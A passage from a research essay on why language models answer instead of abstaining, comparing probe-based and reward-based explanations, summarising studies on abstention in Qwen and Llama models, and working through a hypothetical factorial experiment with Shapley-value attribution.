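| Works | Works | The signal survives, but the model no longer acts on it |
| Fails | Works | The information survives in a different form |
| Fails | Fails | The signal is gone, or a simple probe can't read it |

If the incentive account is right, a new probe should work. If the probe failed, damaged self-knowledge would be the better explanation for lost abstention. But a working probe would not be enough to show that the reward was the cause, because demonstrations can also make a model more willing to answer. Researchers would have to repeat the test on copies of the model trained with different rewards.

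Zhang, Wang and colleagues have published much of this comparison. They trained Qwen2.5 7B, Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen3 8B with a reward for correct answers alone, which raised accuracy by 2.4 to 5.9 points. After training, confidence measures based on Llama's outputs were often much worse at separating its right answers from its wrong ones, while most changes in the two Qwen models were modest. The performance of new probes trained on each model's activations stayed comparatively stable. These results fit the top two rows of the table, but they can't distinguish between them because the probe was retrained each time.

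At the same coverage, the accuracy-trained models combined with a probe had a share of wrong answers 1.5 points lower on average than models trained with *TruthRL*'s three-level reward. For Qwen3, the difference was about 5 points. So training that gives no credit for abstaining can still leave enough information for an outside rule to decide well when the model should abstain.

Another of their results suggests that the three-level reward mostly trains models to use a signal they already had. The original models would have got 84.3% of the questions that the reward-trained models declined wrong. The figure was about the same, 84.6%, for questions declined by a rule that measured agreement among the original models' sampled answers. The remaining advantage of reward training came from better answers.

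*Rewarding Efficient Reasoning Improves Abstention on Underspecified Tasks in Reasoning Models* (2026) compared a changed reward with a probe on Qwen3 4B Thinking, using questions that lack necessary information. The changed reward led to higher abstention accuracy (83.4% vs. 79.2%) and a lower rate of needless abstention (18.4% vs. 33.3%). The failure of one probe is therefore weak evidence that the signal is gone.

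When researchers probe the model also matters. *Answering the Unanswerable Is to Err Knowingly* (2025) probes the model during its reasoning, while *Why2Speak* found that probes best matched a model's stated reasons when applied after it had written out its reasoning. A fair test would probe the model both before and after it reasons.

*The Commit-Abstain Circuit* (Nguyen, Xu and colleagues, 2026) compares a model's strongest tendency to begin an answer with its strongest tendency to begin an abstention, before the model writes anything. Across ten instruction-tuned models and three question sets, this difference separated answerable from unanswerable questions with an average AUROC of 0.811. The models still leaned towards answering 27% of the unanswerable questions. Components in earlier layers increased the tendency to answer, and components in later layers reduced it, often by too little.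 Repeating the analysis before and after reasoning training could show whether the early increase had grown or the later correction had weakened.

Yu and colleagues call for an experiment that changes only the confidence signal and measures what the model does. Researchers could also put a confidence score known to be reliable in the prompt, then compare a copy of the model trained with a binary reward to one trained with a three-level reward. If only the three-level copy used the score, the reward would be controlling whether the model acts on what it knows. If both used it equally well, the problem would have been a lack of self-knowledge.

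### Crossing reward with knowledge

Researchers could use a factorial experiment to test every combination of two changes, the share of invented facts a model learns and the reward it is trained with. They would teach some copies of a model half of the invented facts on the test and other copies 90% of them. They would then train some copies from each group with a binary reward and others with a three-level reward. The hypothetical error shares from the earlier example show how to read the results.

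| | Usual reward | Changed reward |
|---|---|---|
| Model knows half of the facts | 0.471 | 0.161 |
| Model knows 90% of the facts | 0.126 | 0.061 |

Changing the reward lowers the error share by 0.310 if done first but by only 0.065 if done after the model has learned more facts, an average of about 0.188. Extra knowledge lowers the share by 0.345 if it comes first and by 0.100 if it comes second, an average of about 0.222. These averages, known in game theory as Shapley values, add up to the total reduction of 0.410, with 46% due to the reward and 54% to knowledge.

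Of 410 errors removed per thousand questions, roughly 65 require the changed reward, 100 require the extra knowledge, and either change alone would remove the other 245. The rule assigns half of those 245 to each cause. This is a reasonable convention, but no experiment can show that it is the right one, so researchers should publish all four error shares as well as the averages.

The split also depends on how hard the test questions are. The next table keeps the two answering styles from the example and again raises the model's knowledge to 90%, but starts with harder or easier questions.

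| Questions known at the start | Starting error share | Reward changed | Knowledge changed | Both changed | Reward's part of the reduction | Knowledge's part |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 0.730 | 0.235 | 0.126 | 0.061 | 42% | 58% |
| 50% | 0.471 | 0.161 | 0.126 | 0.061 | 46% | 54% |
| 80% | 0.213 | 0.086 | 0.126 | 0.061 | 63% | 37% |

The model responds to the reward in the same way in all three rows. But the reward gets most of the credit on the easiest test, because the model has few facts left to learn there, and knowledge gets more on the hardest. A researcher could therefore make either cause look more important by choosing different questions, or by teaching the model more or fewer of the missing facts.

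In a real experiment, the two changes could also interfere with each other. The calculation assumes that the changed reward affects a model's willingness to answer by the same amount, however much the model knows. But if the better-informed model got most of its training questions right, it would still earn more by answering than by abstaining, so the changed reward might barely affect it. Its error share would then stay near 0.126 instead of falling to 0.061. To prevent this, researchers could train every copy on facts that aren't in the test, with the same mixture of known and unknown ones, and vary only how many of the test facts each copy has learned.
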